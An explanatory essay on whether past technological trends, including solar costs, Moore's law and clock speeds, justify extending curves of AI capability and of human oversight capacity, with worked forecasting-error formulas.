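# How far past technological change supports extending trends in AI capability and human oversight

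## What it means to extend a trend

Trend extrapolation means forecasting a quantity by continuing the pattern of its past values. Researchers forecast artificial intelligence (AI) by scoring each new system on a set of tasks, plotting the scores against release dates, and extending the curve. Informed people disagree sharply about whether the record of past technologies supports extending AI's curves or counts against it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, name two well-known pieces as the opposite poles: *AI 2027*, a scenario of runaway progress within a few years, and *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that expects AI to spread slowly, as electricity did.

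Some of the disagreement is real, and some of it comes from running together three inferences that need different evidence.

### Three inferences

Extending a trend means predicting a measure's future values from its past ones. If a measure has doubled every year for eight years, a forecaster expects it to double again next year, without considering any other technology. Even people who distrust AI forecasts tend to accept this. According to *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the dangers of such AI, extending a long-steady trend by another year or two often works reasonably well, though trends sometimes change.

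She can also ask how long trends of this kind usually last, using evidence from other technologies. The past cases she treats as comparable are her reference class. People use a reference class, often without noticing, when they liken AI's best-known chart to Moore's law, the repeated doubling over decades of the number of transistors on a computer chip. The comparison makes the AI trend seem more likely to last, but whether that is justified depends on who picks the comparison and why. Nguyen and Fithian point out an important difference between the two trends. The AI chart plots a statistical estimate, which a better method can revise, whereas a transistor count is a physical quantity.

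Predicting social effects from past technologies is a different exercise again. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, likens AI to nuclear technology in its risks, to the Industrial Revolution in its effect on work, and to personal computers, the internet and mobile phones in the way it spreads. He concludes that history offers no true singularity, because new norms and institutions eventually absorbed every upheaval. There is an obvious weakness in this: a technology that had ended civilisation could not appear on anybody's list. Makrehchi does leave room for catastrophe, and he proposes five tests for a break with the past:

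- whether simple models keep predicting AI performance
- whether systems start to improve themselves without human oversight
- whether audits and incident reports still reduce harm
- whether computing power, energy and data still limit progress
- whether labour markets, schools and law can adapt within years

Only the test of whether simple models keep predicting performance measures whether a curve continues. The other tests could have either result even if the curve stayed perfectly regular.

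A person can correctly predict how fast AI will improve and still misjudge the effects. Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that this has already happened. In Hanania's view, the people who predicted very fast improvement were right, which makes the absence of mass job loss or a growth boom even more puzzling. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates the direction of AI progress from the speed and scale of the change, and notes that people who think superintelligence is imminent expect it to transform the world much faster than electricity and the internet did, which took decades.

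Extended trends are hard to interpret because nobody knows which value on the graph corresponds to which event in the world. *If Anyone Builds It* uses the example of perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. Forecasters can extend the perplexity line, but they could not have worked out from it how well a model would play chess. The argument is meant to discourage confident dates for disaster, but it also weakens the case for confident reassurance.

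### Four patterns of growth

"Continuing the pattern" assumes that there is one. Four formulas cover most of the disputes. In them, x is the quantity, x₀ is its starting value, and t is the time since the start; a, r and c are positive constants, and K is a ceiling.

| Pattern | Growth per unit of time | Value at time t |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | a | x₀ + a·t |
| Exponential | r·x | x₀·e^(r·t) |
| Hyperbolic | c·x² | x₀ / (1 − c·x₀·t) |
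| Logistic (S-curve) | r·x·(1 − x/K) | K / (1 + ((K − x₀)/x₀)·e^(−r·t)) |

Linear growth adds the same amount each year. Exponential growth adds the same percentage, so the doubling time is constant, at about 0.69 divided by the growth rate r. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage itself rises with the level. In the simplest version, shown in the table, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the formula reaches infinity at the finite date t = 1/(c·x₀). No real quantity reaches infinity, so a hyperbolic trend must break at some point, but how far it runs first is an open question. Logistic growth starts out like exponential growth, adds the most per year around its inflection point at half the ceiling, and then levels off.

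The choice of formula can matter more than the data. If a quantity is 1 today and 2 a year from now, then after two years a linear formula gives 3, an exponential formula gives 4, and a hyperbolic formula reaches infinity.

More data would soon separate those three, but an exponential and a logistic curve are much harder to tell apart. In the next table, every series starts at 1 and initially doubles each year. One has no ceiling, and the other two have ceilings of 10,000 and 1,000.

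| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 10,000 | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| 6 | 64.0 | 63.6 | 60.2 |
| 8 | 256 | 250 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 2,906 | 804 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 6,210 | 943 |

Through year 4 the three columns agree to within 1.5 percent, a difference far too small to measure in an AI system. By year 14 the series with the lower ceiling is at less than 6 percent of the exponential. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that publishes the most-cited AI trend, gives this as a reason for not fitting logistic curves to its data. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that when only the left side of the curve is available, small differences in the data produce wildly different ceilings. That is correct, and it is a reason not to publish an estimate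 of the ceiling, but it isn't evidence that there is no ceiling.

The table also shows why short extrapolations are safer than long ones. Suppose a forecaster knows only the series with the ceiling of 1,000 and assumes it will keep doubling every year. At year 6, she forecasts 241 for year 8 and is 18 percent too high, which would be a decent forecast in most fields. At year 10, she uses the same method to forecast two years ahead and is too high by a factor of 2.5, but she could not have known from the method that the error would be so much larger.

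Nonlinear progress can speed up or slow down, so the objection that AI progress is "not linear", which people who doubt AI forecasts often raise, is true but doesn't establish which will happen. Exponential and hyperbolic curves are both nonlinear. An exponential also appears as a straight line on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples. Someone who "just extends the line" on such a chart may therefore be forecasting a thousandfold increase over ten doublings.

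### Two measures of AI capability

A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50 or 80 percent, where length is the time a skilled human needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure. Researchers at METR timed human experts on a set of tasks, most of them in software, then tested AI systems on the same tasks and estimated the task length at which each system succeeds half the time. The time horizon measures task difficulty, though many people misread it as how long a system can work unattended.

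The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives each AI model a single score that combines its results on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) describes the method, which puts model capability and benchmark difficulty on one scale, so that a model's expected result on a benchmark depends on the difference between the two. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the statistics come from educational testing, where examiners wanted to compare students who had sat different exams. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

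The steady rise of the ECI and the explosive rise of METR's time horizon can describe the same progress in AI. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. If that relation holds, models that gain 10 points a year follow a straight line on Epoch's chart and an exponential with a six-month doubling time on METR's, so extending either curve gives the same forecast. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis*, calls the two graphs essentially one picture with a transformed vertical axis.

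Lewis argues more broadly that a forecaster has to go from the measurement to the thing measured, and then to what people care about, and that each step can stretch or compress the scale. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets 4, but nobody would say 50 percent better. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, similarly objects to reading slopes and inflection points off benchmark scores, because that arithmetic is meaningful only if the scores have natural units.

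Epoch AI holds that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on its capability scale, the ECI. Lewis replies that this is true only because of the curve Epoch assumed when it turned test results into scores. He seems to be right, but rankings mostly stay the same when the scale changes, and a forecast of next year's ECI can still turn out right or wrong. Words like "exponential" and "accelerating" are meaningful only if the speaker names the measure.

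### How a trend can fail

Extrapolation can fail in several ways, and not all of them overestimate change. A trend can slow, as the logistic curves in the table do, or it can stop, and in both cases the forecast overestimates the change.

A trend can also speed up, and then extending it at the old rate predicts too little. A lasting change of rate in either direction is called a structural break, and AI may be going through one. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR reviewed internal data at the AI company Anthropic and estimated that by October 2026 its models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

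A discontinuity is a single jump in a trend, worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. If a quantity has grown by 10 percent a year and then doubles overnight, it has made about seven years of progress at once. The rate may return to normal afterwards, so a discontinuity need not be a structural break, although the two look alike while they are happening.

The most awkward failure is when a trend continues but stops measuring what matters, because the forecaster's predictions keep coming true. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that this is happening in AI. He uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that systems handle much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmark curves imply, and that the gap is growing.

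METR's own researchers have moved toward less tidy tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR found that exponential improvement continued for some capabilities, but when it asked AI models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. A forecaster who had extended the curve for checkable tasks could be right about those tasks and still mislead someone who wanted to know about research judgment.

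### Capability and oversight

All of this concerns what AI systems can do. How much of their work people can understand and check is a separate quantity and may not follow the same curve.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines several terms for human oversight. The paper is about AI research and development (R&D), the work of building AI systems, which companies increasingly hand to AI, but the terms also fit other work. People have oversight of a process to the extent that they understand it and exercise informed control over it, for instance by reviewing AI output for errors. Oversight demand is how much oversight the process needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to provide it, which comes from expertise, human labour and monitoring tools. The oversight gap is demand minus the oversight that people actually achieve.

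That definition should refer to achievement rather than capacity, because a company may have the staff and tools but leave them idle, out of negligence or to save money. The gap can therefore widen even while capacity grows.

Chan and colleagues list ways in which automation could widen or narrow the gap. AI could free researchers' time for checking, leave fuller logs than human workers do, run monitoring tools around the clock and perhaps make fewer errors than people. But it could also produce more work than anyone can review, or results that people find harder to follow. Companies might employ fewer researchers, and those who remain might lose the hands-on knowledge that lets them spot mistakes. Faster progress would also raise the stakes of each decision. The list doesn't establish which way the gap will move. That has to be measured, and there is no agreed unit for doing so. Chan and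 colleagues discuss changes in the demand for oversight but not its absolute level.

The capability curve cannot replace the missing oversight curve, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the volume of AI work that needs review doubles every year, while the number of competent reviewers grows by 10 percent a year. Both trends are exponential and could be perfectly steady. After five years there is 32 times as much work and 1.6 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer faces about 20 times the original load. Whether the oversight gap has grown depends on whether better tools let one person check 20 times as much, and on whether anyone pays for those tools.

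## Solar panels and 52 other technologies: trend forecasts tested on past data

We can test whether trends are worth extending by making a forecast from the data available in some past year and comparing it with what happened. This is called hindcasting, and it is most informative when it covers many technologies, because a single famous success or failure proves little. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) hindcasts the costs of 53 technologies and derives a formula for how large the errors should be. The results show how wrong a very simple extrapolation tends to be, and how the error depends on the length of the record and how far ahead the forecast is. They don't transfer directly to AI, because they concern cost rather than capability.

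### Six years of costs, up to twenty years ahead

Each series gives the yearly cost of one unit of a product, adjusted for inflation. Most of the data come from a collection at the Santa Fe Institute. Nearly three-quarters of the 53 series are industrial chemicals such as polystyrene and ammonia, and the rest include transistors, beer, milk, wind turbines and solar panels. Costs fell by about 1 percent a year for carbon black and by more than 50 percent a year for DNA sequencing.

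For each technology, Farmer and Lafond made forecasts from every possible past year. They used only the six most recent yearly costs at that point, which contain five yearly changes, to forecast every later year in the series up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. They chose such a short record to get many forecasts rather than accurate ones.

The method works on the logarithm of cost, so that an exponential decline becomes a straight line. The forecaster takes the average yearly step over the record and continues it from the latest cost. Behind this is a model in which each year's log cost, y, equals last year's plus a constant and a random shock:

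y(t+1) = y(t) + μ + n(t+1)

Here μ is the drift, the underlying yearly change, and n is a shock that averages zero. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. If a silicon shortage raises the price of solar panels by 20 percent, someone forecasting from a straight line fitted to all the points expects the price to return to that line. In a random walk the increase stays, so the next forecast starts from the higher price. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short range.

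### Where the error comes from

Suppose a forecaster has m yearly changes on record and wants the cost τ years ahead. What happens is

y(t+τ) = y(t) + τ·μ + (the sum of τ future shocks)

She does not know the true drift μ, so she uses her estimate μ̂ and ignores the shocks, which she cannot foresee:

forecast = y(t) + τ·μ̂

Subtracting the forecast from the outcome gives

error = τ·(μ − μ̂) + (the sum of τ future shocks)

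Call the standard deviation of the yearly shocks K, so that each shock has variance K². If the shocks are independent, their variances add, and τ of them contribute τ·K². The drift estimate is an average of m yearly changes, so its variance is K²/m. The forecast multiplies any mistake in the drift by τ, which multiplies the variance by τ², so that this part contributes τ²·K²/m. Past shocks caused the mistake in the drift and future shocks cause the rest, so the two parts are independent and also add:

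variance of the error = K²·A, where A = τ + τ²/m

With five yearly changes on record, as in most of the test, A grows like this:

| Years ahead (τ) | From future shocks (τ) | From the uncertain slope (τ²/5) | A | Slope's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 17% |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 67% |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 100 | 80% |

The two sources of error are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data. For longer forecasts, uncertainty about the slope contributes more, and with five years of data it accounts for four-fifths of the variance at 20 years. So even if a technology's underlying rate never changes, most of the error in a ten-year forecast based on five years of data will come from estimating that rate badly.

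Shocks to solar panel prices have a standard deviation of about 0.15 in log terms. With five yearly changes on record, A is 30 for a forecast ten years ahead, so the standard error is 0.15 times the square root of 30, or 0.82. The actual price will typically be within a factor of 2.3 of the forecast. With 33 changes on record, A falls to 13 and the factor to 1.7.

The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same few years, which gives only a rough idea of how far to trust the trend. Farmer and Lafond show that estimating K multiplies the expected squared error, measured against the estimated K, by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 when m is 5 (six yearly costs). Large errors also become more common than a normal distribution would imply.

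Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. Across the 53 series, the shock size K was roughly 0.02 plus three-quarters of the yearly decline in log cost. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this, but they suggest that faster progress may amplify fluctuations, or that investors face a trade-off between risk and return.

### How well the formula matched

The forecast errors grew with the horizon about as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice what independent shocks would produce.

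Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to autocorrelation, meaning that a shock in one year tends to carry over into the next. Two good years in a row move the cost further from the forecast than a good year followed by a bad one. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter, θ, for the strength of the carry-over and set it to 0.63. This multiplies the variance by about 1.9 at long range, and the predicted errors then closely match the actual ones from 3 to 20 years ahead. At one and two years, the actual errors are somewhat larger than predicted, but chance could explain the difference.

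Farmer and Lafond chose the value 0.63 to produce this match, which makes it less impressive. When they estimated the carry-over directly from the individual series and averaged the results, they got about 0.25, and their statistical tests rejected that value as too low to explain the errors. They point out, fairly, that one adjustable number was not guaranteed to fit twenty horizons at once. But the chosen value probably reflects other faults in the model as well as true carry-over.

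Farmer and Lafond acknowledge several clear structural breaks in their data, which they did not model. Their overall results include the forecasts that these breaks spoiled, and show that breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. This is reassuring about a portfolio of technologies, but a break can still spoil the forecast for any one of them.

When Farmer and Lafond lengthened the record behind each forecast from 4 yearly changes to 16, the errors fell about as much as the formula predicts for a constant rate of progress. If rates changed often, a short record would forecast better than a long one because old data would mislead. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, costs tended to fall a little more slowly than predicted, though few series were long enough to test this.

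### Time or cumulative production?

All of these forecasts use time as their only predictor. An older rule instead uses cumulative production, the total number of units ever made. The engineer Theodore Wright proposed it in 1936 after studying aircraft costs. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing.

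The distinction matters for policy because a government can speed up the fall in solar costs by buying panels early only if building panels lowers costs. If costs fall with time whatever anyone does, the government can wait for solar power to become cheap.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared forecasts from six formulas for 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with the calendar rule close behind. A formula based on each year's production, which represents economies of scale, did worse at short range. A formula by Nordhaus that combined time with cumulative production fitted the past well but forecast so erratically that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. A good fit to existing data is weak evidence that a formula will forecast well, especially if the formula has more parameters than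 its rivals.

The calendar rule and Wright's law perform so similarly because production itself usually grows exponentially. Sahal pointed out in 1979 that if cost falls at a steady rate and cumulative production rises at a steady rate, each rule implies the other. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) reports that the log of solar panel cost fell by about 0.12 a year while the log of cumulative production rose by about 0.32. Cumulative production therefore doubled roughly every 2.2 years. Dividing 0.12 by 0.32 gives 0.38, the exponent in Wright's law, which means that each doubling cut the cost by 23 percent. A forecaster could also describe the same history as a fall of about 11 percent a year and fit the data about equally well.

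Lafond and colleagues tested the two rules on 51 technologies. Their forecasts with Wright's law used the production that actually followed, which a real forecaster could not have known. Despite this large advantage, Wright's law did only slightly better than the other rule. They also stress that the link between production and cost may not be causal, since cheaper products sell more, and they cite other research in which costs kept falling exponentially although experience did not grow exponentially.

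Wright's law and the calendar rule would give different forecasts if production growth changed sharply. If the growth rate halved, Wright's law implies that the yearly cost decline would halve too, while the calendar rule implies no change. According to Nagy and colleagues, their database had too few such cases to determine which rule is right. The hindcasts therefore show that cost trends persist while effort keeps growing at its usual rate, but they provide much less evidence about what happens when that growth stops.

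### Solar forecasts and what followed

In the 1950s a watt of solar capacity cost $256, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 it cost 82 cents. Farmer and Lafond extended the trend since 1980, a fall of about 10 percent a year, to 2030. They gave roughly a 5 percent chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. Their inputs imply a median price of about 15 cents, with a 95 percent range from about 2 cents to a little over a dollar. The actual price could easily fall within a range that wide, so the accuracy of the median is a stricter test of the forecast.

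Early evidence suggests that the forecast was, if anything, too cautious. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that the cost of complete solar systems fell by 15 percent a year between 2010 and 2020. This is only a partial check, because the decade overlaps with the data behind the forecast and a complete system includes more than panels. Farmer and Lafond had noted that the other parts were getting cheaper more slowly than the panels, which makes the rapid overall decline more striking.

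Large models of energy and the economy did far worse. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of solar costs for that decade from nine modelling teams. The average projected decline was 2.6 percent a year, and no projection reached 6 percent. If a system cost 100 in 2010, the average projection implies a cost of 77 in 2020, while the actual rate of decline gives 20. A fall of 10 percent a year would have given 35, which is much closer.

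The modellers did not intend these projections as forecasts, but governments use such models to plan climate policy. Many of the models already include Wright's law, but their builders also limit how fast solar power can spread and set floors below which its cost can never fall. Way and colleagues found that actual costs had repeatedly fallen below these floors, and they knew of no evidence for having them. Assuming that a trend must soon hit a limit is also a forecast, and for solar power it was consistently wrong.

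The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, also overestimated solar costs and underestimated deployment. In its most favourable scenario for renewables, solar panels would supply 16 percent of the world's electricity in 2050, a figure the agency had recently raised from 11 percent. Farmer and Lafond contrasted this with a simple extrapolation. Solar energy had grown by 42.5 percent a year for three decades and supplied about 0.22 percent of the world's energy, so if it kept growing at that rate, it would reach 20 percent of the total in 2027.

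That extrapolation has failed. To be on schedule, solar would need to supply about 14 percent of the world's energy in 2026, several times its real share. Farmer and Lafond gave no error estimate for the extrapolation, and they warned that production is more likely than cost to depart from an exponential. In the fastest scenario of a 2022 paper by Way, Farmer and colleagues, solar grows more slowly than its long-run trend. The cost trend held up better than most experts expected, but extending the deployment trend just as mechanically gave a date that was much too early.

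### Experts against models

Experts may have been unusually wrong about solar power. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) made a broader comparison in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, using six energy technologies for which researchers had earlier asked experts for cost forecasts. They compared the experts' forecasts, and those the calendar rule and Wright's law would have given from the data of the time, with actual costs in 2019. The models' medians were closer than the experts', and their ranges contained the actual cost much more often.

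Experts mostly failed by being too sure. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) describes the same fault in earlier reviews, where outcomes too often fell outside the ranges that experts gave. Concern for reputation may play a part. Quartz quotes the energy researcher Gambhir as saying that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80 percent fall in cost over ten years, even though the cost of solar power had fallen that much.

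The models in this comparison also predicted too little progress for almost every technology. Meng and colleagues suspect that policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector, which would be a structural break affecting several series at once. In CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, Anadon, who co-wrote the comparison, cautions that it covers a single period and technologies whose costs move together. Six technologies that benefit from the same policies provide much less evidence than six independent tests would. The bias is also the opposite of the one Farmer and Lafond found at long range, so neither result supports a general rule that trend forecasts are too optimistic or too cautious.

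Expert knowledge may be more useful when experts are asked about a technology's characteristics. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customising, then converted the answers into likely rates of cost decline. When they checked the method on onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 percent. The method could help forecast the costs of new technologies, which have no trend to extend.

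### Coal and nuclear power

The price of coal, adjusted for inflation, has shown no long-term trend for about 150 years. It has moved up and down by a factor of about three, and Farmer and Lafond could not distinguish it from a random walk with zero drift. Mining technology improved enormously, but miners used up the easy deposits and had to dig less accessible ones. Coal is also a traded commodity, so buyers and sellers would act in advance on any price fall they could foresee.

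Electricity from coal combines both kinds of behaviour, because its cost depends on a technology, the power plant, and a commodity, coal. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010), by McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, separates the two. Power plants became cheaper for much of the twentieth century, until the trend reversed around 1980. Fuel made up about 40 percent of the total cost, so even free power plants could not have cut the total by more than 60 percent. A forecaster who extended the decline in plant costs would have missed both the reversal and the limit set by the price of coal.

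The cost of nuclear electricity in the United States rose by a factor of two or three over the decades that Farmer and Lafond plot, and for a long time forecasts of that cost were too low by about a factor of three. Experts were therefore too pessimistic about solar power and too optimistic about nuclear power. Looking at the existing cost trends would have corrected both errors.

Extrapolation works less well for nuclear power. Deployment rose rapidly in the 1970s, at a rate similar to the recent growth of solar and wind, and then levelled off. Farmer and Lafond remark that a forecast from the production trend in 1980 would have been far more optimistic than one made when they were writing. Rising costs were a reason to doubt that the growth would continue, but production data alone did not show them.

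### Did the test favour technologies that improved?

To get their 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond started with 66 series and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, crude oil, petrol and maize. They disclosed this and said they were interested in technologies that improve. But they applied the filter to each complete series, including the years that the hindcasts were meant to predict. A product that became cheaper for eight years and then more expensive could therefore be excluded, even though this is the kind of reversal that a trend forecast would miss.

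They checked whether their results depended on the sample by repeatedly removing a random half of the technologies, and the errors grew in the same way. This check cannot detect the bias, though, because the remaining half has passed the same filter. The filter may still have distorted the size of the errors less than one would fear, because the error formula does not require costs to fall and fits a flat series such as coal with a drift of zero. Putting the 13 series back and repeating the test would show how large the distortion is.

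A deeper bias comes from which technologies end up in the database. Researchers mostly write about the costs of products that succeeded, and a product that never sold leaves no price history. Lafond and colleagues say their sample is probably strongly biased for reasons like these. Way and colleagues say the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly flat after inflation. One of their examples is carbon capture, whose cost has not fallen in 50 years of commercial use.

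An investor therefore cannot use the test to predict whether a new technology will start to improve. The test is better evidence about whether a technology that has improved for some years will keep improving, which is closer to the question about AI. But the filter on complete series makes even that evidence somewhat too favourable.

### From costs to benchmark scores

A dollar per watt means much the same thing in every year, but Farmer and Lafond call the search for unchanging units a problem throughout technology forecasting. They give television sets as a bad case, because the quality of a set rose while the data recorded only its price. AI benchmarks are worse because a percentage score cannot pass 100. Such a score cannot follow a random walk with drift for long, and a forecaster who applies the formula to it will eventually predict an impossible score.

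The time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index avoid that ceiling, and either could go into the formula (the horizon as a logarithm, the index as it stands). Suppose some measure of AI doubles every year and has six yearly values. If its shocks were as large as the 53 technologies suggest for such a fast trend, K would be about 0.55. The central forecast for five years ahead would be a 32-fold increase, with a one-standard-deviation range from about 6-fold to 180-fold. Autocorrelation would widen that range further. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has shown that AI measures have shocks of that size. Still, they suggest that a five-year record is a much better basis for forecasting substantial progress than for forecasting the date when AI will reach a particular level.

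Trend forecasts have passed tests on performance as well as cost. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes a test in which every held-out transistor count from 2014 to 2018 fell within the predicted range. But the time horizon is a statistical estimate rather than a count, and the formula has no term for changes in the tasks or method used to make that estimate. Human oversight cannot go into the formula because it still has no agreed unit.

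Wright's law may offer the most useful lesson for AI. A chart of AI progress over time leaves out the money, computing power and research effort behind each point, just as the calendar rule leaves out production. This does little harm while those inputs grow at a steady rate. If their growth slowed, a forecaster would need to know how far progress depends on them, and the cost data include too few cases of slowing growth to estimate that.

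## Computer chips and aircraft: trends that stopped while others went on

For about three decades, computer chips gained transistors and ran at ever higher clock speeds (the number of basic steps a chip takes per second). In the mid-2000s clock speeds levelled off, but transistor counts kept rising. Similarly, airliners stopped getting faster at the end of the 1950s, while the aircraft speed record kept climbing until 1976. In both cases, a forecaster needed to know how engineers were achieving each gain and who was paying for it, because past values alone could not show which trend would stop.

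### Moore's two forecasts

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) described how the cost of each component depends on how many a chip has. With too few, each bears a large share of the cost of the silicon and the package, but with too many, defects ruin too many chips. The number that made each component cheapest was about 50 and had been doubling roughly every year. Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, expected the doubling to continue for at least ten years, bringing the number to 65,000 by 1975.

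Moore had about four years of data when he predicted ten doublings in ten years, or growth of about a thousandfold. By Farmer and Lafond's formula, uncertainty about the slope makes up 71 percent of the error variance when someone extends four yearly changes by ten years, so his forecast could easily have gone badly wrong. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips*, nine doublings followed, so he was off by a factor of two.

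His second forecast was more careful. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, identified the causes of the growth since 1959 in the number of components on the most complex chips, which was about 65,000-fold. Chips had become 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had allowed 32 times as many components in the same area. Together these explained a 640-fold increase, leaving a factor of about 100 for what he called "circuit and device cleverness", mainly ways of wasting less space between components.

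Moore saw no reason for the growth in chip size or the narrowing of lines to slow down soon. But the newest memory chips had almost no wasted space left, and he thought cleverer design could contribute at most another factor of four. He therefore expected doublings to come about every two years by the end of the decade. This roughly matches the earlier contribution of larger chips and finer lines, which had together produced 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 1.7 years. The Computer History Museum's *1965* gives another reason for the lower rate: Moore's newer data included more microprocessors, which were less dense than memory chips.

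Moore was able to forecast a structural break in his own trend because he knew which factors had produced it and that one of them was nearly exhausted.

### Why clock speeds levelled off

Clock speeds depended on a different rule, Dennard scaling, which Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out in 1974. When engineers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage in the same proportion, it switches faster and uses much less energy per switch. That energy is proportional to the transistor's capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) multiplied by the square of the voltage, so if capacitance and voltage both fall by a factor of k, the energy falls by a factor of k³.

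A typical generation shrank each dimension by a factor of 1.4. The next table shows the effects of one generation, first with the voltage falling as Dennard assumed and then with the voltage fixed.

| After one generation (k = 1.4) | Voltage falls by k | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | 2× | 2× |
| Switching speed | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Energy per switch | 0.36× | 0.71× |
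| Power per transistor at full speed | 0.51× | 1× |
| Power per unit of area | 1× | 2× |

When voltage falls with each generation of chips, a new chip of the same size has twice as many transistors and runs them 1.4 times as fast without giving off more heat. If voltage stays fixed, the heat doubles each generation and is eight times as great after three.

Voltage stopped falling because of leakage. A transistor switches on at a threshold voltage, which designers have to lower along with the supply voltage or the transistor becomes slow. But heat gives some electrons enough energy to cross the transistor even when it is off. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), this leakage grows about tenfold for every 100 millivolts taken off the threshold. Thresholds were once around 800 millivolts, where leakage was negligible. At 300 millivolts it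 would be 100,000 times as large. Making the transistor smaller doesn't change the spread of electron energies, which depends on temperature.

Designers had also been dividing each instruction into shorter steps. This let them double clock speeds every generation, when faster transistors alone would have given 1.4 times, but it used a lot of energy. The National Research Council cites an analysis of Intel's designs in which the Pentium 4 was about 6 times as fast as the older i486, after adjusting for better transistors, but used 23 times the power. By the early 2000s the fastest chips were approaching 130 watts, about the most that air cooling can remove.

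Growth in the speed of single processors slowed quickly and sharply, but did not stop. Speed had risen by 52 percent a year since 1986, with what Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *The MANYCORE Revolution* (2009) calls remarkable consistency, before improvement began to taper off around 2002. By 2006 individual processors were almost three times slower than the old trend implied, though they had still improved by about 16 percent a year over those four years.

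Manufacturers could still make smaller transistors, and they used them to put several processors, called cores, on each chip. Two cores at moderate speed use less energy per calculation than one very fast core, but a program only benefits if programmers can divide its work into parts that run at the same time. Transistor counts therefore kept growing exponentially while ordinary sequential programs stopped speeding up at the old rate. Training a neural network divides up unusually well, so AI developers later benefited enormously from multicore designs that chip designers had adopted reluctantly.

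Complexity made chips harder to check as well as harder to speed up. According to the Berkeley laboratory's account, engineers could no longer practically verify all the logic in designs with hundreds of millions of gates, because there were too many combinations. Its researchers recommended using many small, simple cores, partly because the behaviour of a simple core is easier to predict and verify. Luckily for the designers, the change that made chips easier to check also saved power.

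### A forecast that the industry tried to fulfil

Chip companies planned around Moore's law. From the 1990s they published shared roadmaps that set out what each new generation of chips would require, so that the makers of machines and materials could work to the same dates. A company that fell behind expected its competitors to stay on schedule. Mollick (2006) treats Moore's law as a key example of a self-fulfilling prophecy and argues that foreign competition established it as a fact in the industry. Moore came to agree. In *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, van Gerven quotes him as saying that the law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress".

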